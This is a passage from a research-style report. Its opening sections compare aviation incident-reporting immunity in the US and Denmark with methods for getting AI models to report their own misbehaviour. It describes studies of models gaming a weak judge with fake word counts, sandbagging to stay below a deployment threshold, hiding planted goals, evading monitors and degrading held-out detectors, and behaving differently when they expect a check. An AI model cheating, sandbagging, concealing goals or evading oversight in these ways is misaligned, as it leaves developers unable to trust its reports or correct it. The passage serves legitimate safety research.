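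An employer also can't promise immunity from the courts. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its takeoff because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said the case led to a 50% drop in reporting. If that's right, the prospect of a trial was enough to deter reports, even though the controllers weren't punished.

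Some European aviation bodies have responded by trying to inform prosecutors instead of excluding them. HindSight (2023) describes a course that trains controllers and pilots to advise prosecutors on whether a case deserves a criminal investigation. People from 36 countries had taken part.

### Limited immunity in the United States

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit high ground and killed 92 people. In *Learning from Incidents* (2007), Christensen, a director of the Danish aviation regulator, says this accident led to the first US reporting system. The FAA started the system in 1975 but asked the space agency NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized people would hesitate to confide in the agency that enforced the rules.

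FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the two parts of the protection. The first covers the report. NASA removes identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name, and keeps no copy. The FAA may not use the report to take action against anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The second part applies if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. It can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if all of these conditions hold:

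- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

Someone who breaks a rule by accident has good reason to report it, because the report can't be used as evidence and removes the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway. A pilot who broke the rule on purpose gets no such benefit, so the system probably misses deliberate violations more often than honest errors.

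The word "inadvertent" is also narrower than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a finding that an airman's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so he could not claim the protection. People who hear of such a ruling may be less sure that a report will help them, although the report would remain confidential.

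The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA ASRS's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. These figures show that people use the system, but they are a poor measure of danger. Some people presumably file mainly to protect themselves, and NASA does not verify the reports, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*.

### Denmark's change of law

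Denmark had an error-reporting system before it had strong protections for the people who used it. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal what the reports contained. According to Christensen, the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2000, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television what was discouraging his members from reporting. Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law, which took effect in August 2001.

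Under this law, air traffic controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports must report safety incidents. A person who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for what the report reveals. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report an incident can be fined, and revealing a reporter's identity is also an offense.

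Reporting can still have unwelcome consequences. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that an employer may retrain a controller, limit the positions they can work or withdraw their certification. The employer must do this to restore or protect competence, not to punish. A controller who loses a certificate might not care much about the difference, so the system depends on employers using this power rarely and fairly.

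Reports of losses of separation, where aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose about threefold after Denmark's new immunity law. GAIN Working Group E gives 15 before and 40 to 50 after. People often cite a 65-fold increase as evidence for immunity, because Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the law's first year, compared with 15 the year before. But those two numbers don't measure the same thing, since the new law covered many kinds of events, from technical failures to small departures from procedure.

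Other figures suggest a smaller but still large increase. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), flight reports rose by more than 75%. The higher numbers lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

Immunity was one of several changes. The law also made reporting compulsory and confidential, and Naviair set up a department with six investigators who told the people who filed reports what they had found. The drop in reporting after the 1997 disclosures is some evidence that confidentiality mattered on its own. But no comparable event isolates the effect of immunity, and the duty to report could explain part of the rise in reporting.

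### Bonuses for recording no injuries

Some employers pay a bonus when a crew goes a month without a recorded injury. The bonus gives workers a reason to be careful, but one reported injury costs the whole crew the bonus. Even if nobody threatens them, a worker with a sprained wrist may then say nothing, or colleagues may urge them not to make a fuss.

In the following invented example, the bonus prevents 4 of 40 minor injuries a year, and workers always report serious injuries, which are hard to hide.

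| | Minor injuries | Minor injuries reported | Serious injuries | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Bonus | 36 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Recorded injuries fall by 60%, but the true number falls by only 9%. The scheme would look successful to the employer, who might extend it. One clue to the underreporting is that the share of recorded injuries that are serious rises from a tenth before the bonus to a quarter afterwards, which would be odd if the workplace had become much safer. A small firm may have too few serious injuries to notice the change.

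The employer also loses useful information. Reports of a series of sprained wrists might have revealed a badly designed machine before it seriously injured someone.

A falling count of detected faults is just as ambiguous in AI training that penalizes each one. Some developers have tried something closer to immunity by rewarding a model for admitting a fault.

### Recent falls in reporting

Two US organizations with an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which staff voluntarily report safety problems, recently received fewer reports and drew different conclusions from the decline.

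The US Air Force's transport and tanker fleet was on course for 543 reports in fiscal year 2025, down 21% from 688 the year before. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining* (2026) treats the decline as a concern.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, whose members operate private charter flights, was more optimistic about a drop in its members' reports, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal effects, better training and better compliance as possible causes, but says that members may also be reporting less of what happens. Recorded violations of regulations fell from six to zero over the same months. This fits with better training and compliance, but if the foundation learns of violations through the reports, recorded violations would also fall when people stop reporting.

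NASA's system received about 11,000 reports a month in 2025, so people in US aviation had not generally stopped reporting. The decline in charter operators' reports could mean that they had fewer incidents or that they became less willing to report them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline encouraging and said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

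Data that don't depend on crews reporting their own mistakes could help settle such cases. Airlines can analyze recordings from their aircraft or send observers on ordinary flights. If reports fell while the recordings showed as many problems as before, crews would probably be withholding reports. Observers provide weaker evidence than recordings because a crew may fly more carefully when watched.

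### Limits and costs of immunity

Supporters of just culture treat a rise in reports as a healthy sign. That is reasonable when people had been hiding incidents, but a rise can also mean that more is going wrong. Reports also make people safer only if the organization fixes the problems reported. Christensen lists failure to do this as a possible weakness of reporting systems, since the best response can be hard to choose and organizations may keep using the same solutions.

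He also gives an example of reporting that seems to have helped. Danish reports drew attention to private pilots who entered runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. It recorded 23 such incidents that year, 52 in 2003, and then 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The jump in 2003 may have come from greater awareness. The later fall is more persuasive because Danish reporting in general did not collapse, but the figures don't account for how much private pilots flew, and there is no comparison group.

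The link between openness and safety in hospitals was still uncertain 15 years after Edmondson's first study. Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, studied 279 nursing units and noted at the outset that little was known about how a learning climate reduces errors. To find out whether openness makes patients safer, hospitals need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what staff choose to report.

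Immunity can also be unfair. GAIN Working Group E argues that a blanket amnesty covering sabotage or reckless behavior would offend employees' sense of justice, and that they would not take it seriously. The US and Danish exclusions answer much of this objection, but each exclusion gives people another reason to wonder whether their own case qualifies for immunity. Someone who has made a serious mistake, and whose report would be especially useful, may be the least certain of protection.

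The public also gives up access to the reports, which Denmark exempted from its freedom of information law. The regulator publishes anonymized summaries instead, and outsiders have to rely on it to include incidents that might embarrass the aviation industry or the regulator itself.

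## Does rewarding honest admissions work better than penalizing the act?

An organization that wants honest reports has to decide how to treat the people who make them. An AI developer faces a similar decision if it asks a model to report its own misbehavior.

Suppose a model cheats on a task for a reward of 1, and the developer then asks whether it followed the instructions. If one reward covers both the answer and the report, and the penalty for cheating is 2, admitting the cheating yields 1 − 2 = −1. If a detector catches 40% of the cheating that models deny, denying it yields 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average, so training would favor denial.

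The alternative is to score the report separately, for honesty alone. The report then doesn't affect the answer's reward, so training only compares one report with another. In the second row of the table, a judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

| Scoring | Model admits cheating | Model denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the answer and the report | −1 | 0.2 |
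| Separate reward for the report | 0.9 | 0.5 |

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with separate scoring, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession" with three parts:

- the explicit and implied instructions that the answer should have followed
- whether it followed each one, with reasons
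- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

A second model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score is used only to train the confession. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can earn a separate reward for admitting it.

Rewarding honest admissions works only if honesty is easier than a convincing lie, because the judge doesn't know for certain whether the model misbehaved. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of cheating on successfully, so cheating earns more reward on average. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and a judge can check one specific claim more easily than it can search for every possible fault. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an admission earns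 more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to pass by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. During training, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This supports scoring confessions separately from answers, since the judge's errors encouraged cheating in the answers without encouraging lies about it. However, the task made confessions easy to judge, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once somebody points it out.

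In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess averaged 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all runs, not of violations. If the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

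OpenAI does not claim that confessions reduce misbehavior. In the word-count experiment, the model learned to cheat while learning to confess. Its disposition to cheat remained, but the confessions let the developer see it.

### What confession training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to state that the misbehavior broke an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misbehavior had happened. The model could have become more thorough rather than more honest. To measure honesty, the tests would have to include cases where the untrained model lies in its confession.

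Results got worse on one test, which involved sandbagging. The model was told that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. After confession training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong without saying that it was trying to stay below the limit. A commenter on the post worried that the training might help with reward hacking while making other misalignment harder to detect. Barak and colleagues replied that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why, and that a model may not know everything that influenced it. A developer trying to correct a disposition needs to know why, because a wrong answer given to stay below a limit needs a different correction from one caused by ignorance.

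The confession's fixed structure is another limitation, because a model may answer the developer's questions honestly and still not mention a problem nobody asked about. On many of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped on some. Many of those tests concern the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they could still be useful if models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

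### Models with something to hide

A harder test is whether training can make a model honest when it would otherwise lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a second goal alongside its main task and told it to keep that goal secret. In one case, the model was booking flights for conference visitors, and its hidden goal was to use only American Airlines, although those flights were far more expensive. When the researchers later asked about hidden goals, ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to having one.

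The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 short exchanges about high-school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden goals. After this training, the model's answers under questioning separated runs with a hidden goal from runs without one almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is perfect). Further questioning revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

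After training, the model's honesty about school questions extended to its secret instructions, but the model still achieved its hidden goals and evaded a separate monitor about as often as before.

The effect depended on the model admitting its own falsehoods. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers as context and trained only the admissions, most of the effect disappeared. On very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to make factually correct admissions that contradicted its beliefs had little effect on its honesty elsewhere. Training it to make admissions that matched its mistaken beliefs worked much better. A judge that penalizes sincere mistakes might therefore weaken the honesty it is meant to teach.

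The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow a system prompt that conflicted with a user's request, with compliance falling from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think the model revealed its goals partly because it was less inclined to follow the instruction to keep them secret, but that this was probably not the main cause. They also caution that their results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training, which it might be unable to describe.

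Some models trained to lie were harder to correct. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models in five settings where they were often dishonest. In one, the researchers had trained a model to obey coded instructions and deny knowing about them. Training on honest answers to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it further, but only to 65%. Teaching a model a separate honest personality, an idea similar to OpenAI's separate report, worked less well than these simpler methods.

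### When an admission replaces the answer

A confession follows an answer, so a developer can score the two separately. But a model that says "I don't know" instead of answering gives up the reward it might have earned for an answer. Hochberg's proposal to reward honest reports that a task can't be solved involves the same tradeoff.

*Honesty Is a Race* includes a test of this with grade-school mathematics. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. If the model answers correctly with probability s, answering earns s − (1 − s)λ on average. This is better than admitting ignorance when

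λ < s / (1 − s)

The small model in the experiment got 70% of its answers right, which puts the threshold at about 2.3. It still kept answering in a run where λ was about 3, perhaps because it improved during training. In two runs where λ was about 9, the heavy penalty on wrong answers eventually led it to claim ignorance on almost every problem, including many it could have solved.

In the main experiments, bluffing is the safe choice. In one task, a model judges whether a short Python function is correct. If it says the function has a bug, it must provide an input on which the function fails, and it earns r only if a checker confirms the failure. If it says the function is correct, it earns b without any check, so it can bluff by calling a faulty function correct.

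As noted earlier, honesty should survive if sr/b is above 1, where s is now the share of honest attempts that succeed. Below that threshold, honest attempts become rarer, but training with the checker also makes the model better at them. Honesty recovers if s rises enough to bring sr/b above 1 before the model stops making honest attempts.

The table gives results from logic problems in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In the lottery runs, each honest attempt earned a reward with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate.

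| sr/b at the start | Runs that ended honest, with the checker | Runs that ended honest, with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

With the checker, no run that started at 0.80 recovered. In the four runs that started at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to 6–48% before rising to 68–85%. The success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which brought sr/b to about 1.06.

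Training on correct functions also reinforces the unchecked verdict "correct", and this habit spreads to faulty functions. A run can therefore drift toward bluffing at first, even when honesty gets a higher reward.

A larger reward for finding bugs can prevent the early drift, but it also encourages false alarms. With sr/b at 2, the two code models still recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs after training, about as many as before. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%. *Honesty Is a Race* suggests starting with a generous reward and cutting it once the model's success rate has risen. In three runs on harder logic problems, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained on the lower reward from the start. These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion weights, and each code result comes from a single run.

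When the model's honesty fell sharply on the logic problems, a probe fitted before training still separated true statements from false ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The model still had the information but had stopped reporting it. Rewarding confessions separately might recover it, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Trivial and unrecognized faults

A model can confess accurately to minor faults and leave out a serious one. In the discussion of confessions, a commenter imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If the penalty is P for a discovered omission and L for a misunderstood explanation, disclosure has the lower expected penalty only when 0.001P > 0.05L, which means P must be more than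 50 times L.

Barak and colleagues replied that they are exploring judges with more computing time than the model they assess, and that they heavily penalize confessions that omit tampering or judgment calls. They also pointed out that a model can report a difficult decision without knowing the right answer. For instance, it can say that a case was borderline when it is unclear whether a safety policy requires a refusal.

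The commenter expected confessions to work for blatant cheating but was less confident about faults that are hard to verify even when a model describes them. In those cases, a model could learn to report whatever a human would conclude from the visible evidence, and this might be rewarded as much as the truth. Barak and colleagues answered that a model can't predict its judge perfectly, so admitting the fault is safer. This argument is reasonable for current models but weakens as models get better at predicting what a judge will notice.

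Even an honest model can't confess a fault it doesn't recognize, which was the problem in most of the cases where OpenAI's model failed to confess. Such a failure is less worrying as a sign of deception, but the fault can do just as much harm.

Another commenter suggested building training tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that the developer knows about, and rewarding the model for reporting them, so the judge could verify faults it couldn't otherwise find. But a model that recognized these tasks might learn to confess only on them. OpenAI's method partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need labels of misbehavior, so the company can use it throughout ordinary training.

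### Using admissions for punishment

Once a model confesses, the developer may want to penalize what it admitted. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic suggest, for example, that an honest version of a model could help set the rewards for the version in training.

If the penalty applies to the confession as well as the answer, training again favors silence. The developer could instead penalize only the answer and keep rewarding the confession for honesty. Training would then not reward denial directly, but the developer would be using the confession to detect cheating. Answers that led to no admission would earn more reward, so training could favor cheating that the model doesn't recognize as cheating, or answers containing text that misleads the model when it writes its confession. Barak and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which a model trained to confess by reflex tries to "jailbreak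 itself" by adding such text. They would still consider it significant progress if models had to do this to cheat undetected.

The closest experiment is in *hacktrace*, which penalized models using a probe based on self-reports, though not on written confessions. Late in training, the cheating rate was 0.8% with this probe and 1.0% with the detector trained on observed cheating. The penalty did not lead to widespread hidden cheating, but the probe's growing false alarms made the self-report signal less useful.

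A model that understands its training might also withhold an admission because it expects to be corrected, even if confessing has never lowered its reward. Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line that lets the offender keep the gains. This protection is broader than the immunity offered to pilots, which generally excludes deliberate violations. Broader protection makes sense for models because developers most need to hear about deliberate cheating.

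One commenter proposed treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. Developers could then repair a faulty task, which would remove the opportunity to cheat without lowering the reward for the confession that exposed it. Unreported cheating would still earn reward, though, as it would if developers relied on a monitor to find faulty tasks.

A developer could also question a separate copy of the model. Li and colleagues tried this by asking their honesty-trained copy about work done by the original GPT-4.1. The copy detected hidden goals slightly less well than when it had done the work itself, and it recovered fewer details. It also became vulnerable to decoys, innocent explanations that the researchers supplied to cover up the real goal. Penalizing the original model based on the copy's reports would not train the copy to be silent, because the copy's weights would stay fixed.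 But the original could still learn to misbehave in ways the copy doesn't report.

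## How can removal be told from concealment, and what do current models show?

Removal, conditional suppression and concealment can each reduce the training detector's flags. To tell which happened, a developer has to examine evidence that the detector didn't cover. The table lists six ways to do this and what result to expect from each in a clear case.

| Test | If the tendency is gone | If it is suppressed or concealed |
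|---|---|---|
| A detector kept out of training | Its flags fall about as far as the training detector's | Its flags fall much less |
| Situations far from training | Good behavior continues | Misbehavior returns, perhaps in a new form |
| A probe refitted after training | It finds little sign of misbehavior in new attempts | It separates bad attempts from good ones again |
| Retraining | The behavior returns no faster than a model first learns it | The behavior returns much faster |
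| An audit by people who don't know the flaw | They find nothing | They find the flaw, if their methods are good enough |
| Changing whether the model expects a check | Behavior stays the same | Behavior gets worse when the model expects no check |

### A detector kept out of training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training detector flags 40% of a model's attempts before a correction and 2% afterwards. A second detector, not used in the training, flags 40% before and 25% afterwards. If the second detector makes no mistakes, misbehavior has fallen by more than a third. But at least 23% of attempts still contain misbehavior that the training detector misses, so the correction reduced misbehavior much less than the drop from 40% to 2% implies.

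Hochberg proposes a "divergence test" that compares the two monitors in this way, under explicit assumptions about their calibration. The assumptions matter because the second detector makes mistakes too. If it catches a share h of misbehavior and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and if m is the true rate of misbehavior, it flags a share q = hm + f(1 − m) of all attempts. The true rate is therefore

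m = (q − f) / (h − f)

The next table applies this formula to the independent detector in the example, again with invented error rates.

| Stage | Attempts flagged | Misbehavior caught (h) | False alarms (f) | True misbehavior (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 40% | 80% | 10% | 43% |
| After, same error rates | 25% | 80% | 10% | 21% |
| After, more false alarms | 25% | 80% | 25% | 0% |
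| After, less misbehavior caught | 25% | 45% | 10% | 43% |

The same 25% could mean that the correction halved the misbehavior, removed it completely or had no effect. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to measure h and f again after training, for instance by inspecting a sample of attempts by hand.

Training can change a monitor's error rates even if the developer never trains against it. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments at Aether Research with Qwen3-8B, on coding problems the model could pass by writing the expected answer into its program. The researchers penalized whatever one monitor flagged and tracked several others. In one run against a weak language-model monitor, the model began declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect, whether or not it had cheated. The weak monitors stopped flagging the cheating. Stronger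 monitors still flagged it but began flagging honest answers too. One strong monitor's ability to separate cheating from honest answers fell from 0.996 to 0.810, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other held-out detectors gave the cheats lower scores after training but still ranked them above honest work, so a threshold chosen before training would have missed those cheats, but a new one could have caught them. It was hard to predict which detectors would get worse. Training against a probe weakened all the language-model monitors, but training against a strong language model made most of the other detectors better at recognizing cheating. These results come from one small model in one environment. The researchers recommend that developers have some evidence that a held-out detector will still work after training before relying on it.

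A second detector can also support a claim of removal, but its agreement is independent evidence only if it took no part in the training. *MiRL* (2026) trains command-line agents to stop repeating specific errors, then restarts them from points in new tasks where an agent had gone wrong. The rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to a Gemini judge and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a Qwen judge. Three of the four measured errors became rarer under both judges. With ordinary training that rewarded only the outcome, the judges disagreed about one error, retrying a failed command without fixing the cause. Its rate fell according to Gemini but rose from 29.7% to 35.2% according to Qwen, so a developer with only the Gemini judge would have recorded an improvement.

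### Situations far from training

The most direct way to test for conditional suppression is to put the model in unfamiliar situations. Such testing revealed it in Anthropic's cheating model, which behaved well in conversation after safety training but misbehaved when it worked with tools.

A clean result is less informative. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test situations, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% confidence limit), which would mean about 30,000 cases in ten million similar uses. The tests may also offer no opportunity for the kind of misbehavior that remains. Conversely, misbehavior in a new situation may be an unrelated failure that the correction never addressed, rather than a sign that the original disposition remains.

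A more basic problem arises if the model is trying to satisfy whoever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines this reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Adding more situations to the tests or the training doesn't separate them if the reward-seeking model correctly anticipates the grader in each one.

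### Probes after training

A low probe score after training may mean that the model now writes harmless text, or that its activations have moved. If the score rises when a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text, the activations have moved. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 published training runs and found that rescoring this way revealed some problems that probing the trained model had missed. Rescoring missed other failures, which had to be found by checking behavior.

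Refitting a probe to the trained model can recover a signal that has moved, as it did in Goodfire's experiments. But a readable signal isn't proof of a disposition, because a model that never cheats still needs to represent cheating to recognize it in someone else's code. A signal is more useful evidence if it appears in the model's own bad attempts but not in its good ones.

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that forbidding a model to mention a directive may change little inside the model. The researchers gave three open models either a benign or a malign directive and, in some runs, forbade them to mention it. They fitted a probe to distinguish the two kinds of directive in runs without the ban. The probe then classified every case correctly in runs with the ban, including 87 of 87 for Qwen3-14B. However, these models were instructed to conceal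 the directive, and their weights stayed the same. A long series of penalties changes the weights, which could disturb the signal the probe detects.

Comparing saved versions of a model can show when signs of concealment first appeared. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend traced internal features associated with deflecting questions. They appeared only after adversarial training in which the model faced attempts to expose it, not after training to exploit its reward. This is one independent researcher's analysis of one model organism.

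When a probe seems to detect a backdoor that researchers planted, they can check its results against the trigger they chose, but a developer looking for a flaw that arose on its own has no known trigger to check against.

### How fast the behavior returns

Retraining a corrected model on the old misbehavior tests how easily the tendency returns. Suppose an ordinary model needs 200 training steps before it rigs a fifth of its tests, while the corrected model needs only 20. That would suggest the corrected model kept much of what it had learned.

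However, the model may have relearned quickly because it still knew how to rig tests, even if it had lost any tendency to do so. A better comparison would include a third model that knows the same methods but has never tended to use them. If that model also needs about 20 steps to start rigging tests, the quick return is weak evidence of a hidden disposition.

Further training on unrelated material avoids part of this difficulty, because it contains no examples of the misbehavior for the model to learn from. The backdoor in the pirate-style models returned after training on normal speech, so it must have survived the earlier correction. If a behavior does not return, that is weaker evidence that it was removed, since the new training may not have disturbed whatever was suppressing it.

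### Audits by investigators who don't know the flaw

All the tests so far work better if the developer already suspects a particular kind of misbehavior. In an audit, investigators try to find the flaw without knowing what kind to look for. To measure how often audits succeed, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

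The researchers planted each behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it. The models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. One method fine-tuned the models on answers rewritten to omit the confession. The other also used the original confessions as negative examples, which makes it a penalty in this report's sense. The models trained this second way confessed least. All 56 models still showed their planted behavior more strongly than the untrained Llama did, so training against confessions had hidden the behavior without removing it. This result is less surprising given that the same training included examples of the behavior in order to preserve it.

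The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model at length, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated Petri audits | 30.9% |
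| Conversation, plus a direct edit to the activations meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The last tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behavior from documents. Its advantage was modest for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when the researchers had also penalized models for confessing. The average success rates therefore overstate how well these tools work on the models most similar to one that conceals a flaw well.

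An audit that finds nothing should reduce suspicion only moderately. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that a model has a flaw like these, and the investigator never raises a false alarm. If one audit finds nothing, the chance is still 39% with the ordinary investigator and 30% with the best tool. Repeating the audit helps less than these figures imply, because an investigator tends to miss the same things each time. The ordinary investigator recognized a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it found deference in 41 audits and concern for animals in 37. Varying the tools is likely to reveal more than repeating one method.

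Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so these success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model.

### Whether the model expects a check

A model that has lost a disposition should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being watched. Researchers can test this by telling the model in some runs that a reviewer is present and in others that nobody is watching. But the announcement may make the model suspect a test, and it may then behave well in both kinds of run.

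Being watched is also different from being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behavior that depends on oversight. The models' written reasoning cited the reviewer in the scenario, and what that reviewer might do, as the reason for good behavior. Models wrote that the scenario might be a test, and acted on that thought, in fewer than 0.2% of episodes. Checking only for suspicion of testing would have missed almost all of this dependence, although a model can also act on a suspicion it never writes down.

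A model can also behave worse when it seems to be tested. Astral Codex Ten describes a Claude model that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks as misbehaving only when it seemed to be graded. A test disguised as ordinary use would show less misbehavior in such a model than an obvious test would.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts instead of announcing anything in the prompt. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks. If each copy writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader.

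The documents need to contrast the parties' preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style could have been trying to please users. The researchers tested the finished method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party, except that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

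The method doesn't prevent a model from recognizing the task itself as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of this, including one in which GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between grader and user and submitted the code that users preferred.

Behavioral tests also have a theoretical limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, it can imitate a weaker or better-behaved agent so exactly that no evaluator relying on behavior can tell them apart. The model needs this ability only where the evaluator can look. An imperfect imitation can be caught only on a prompt where the model's response differs from the imitated agent's in a way the evaluator notices. The proof doesn't establish how close any current model comes to perfect imitation, but it is a reason to combine behavioral tests with evidence from inside the model.

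### Reward-seeking during training

Højmark and colleagues applied their method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly. Results changed comparatively little for contrasts that didn't involve the grader, such as users versus OpenAI's leadership. The later versions therefore became more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every authority in the documents.

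The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task later turns out to be impossible without it.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader believed to reward finishing the task | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together show that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. A developer who tested only models that believed honesty was rewarded would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might instead have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

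These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the researchers measured reward-seeking mainly on coding tasks. It rose clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence from the other two was mixed. Learning to reward hack seems to increase reward-seeking. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, the same training raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

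Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that a penalty only teaches such a model what the grader penalizes in one setting. The model would then stop the behavior there but still have its reason to misbehave elsewhere. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

### Cheating and admission in released models

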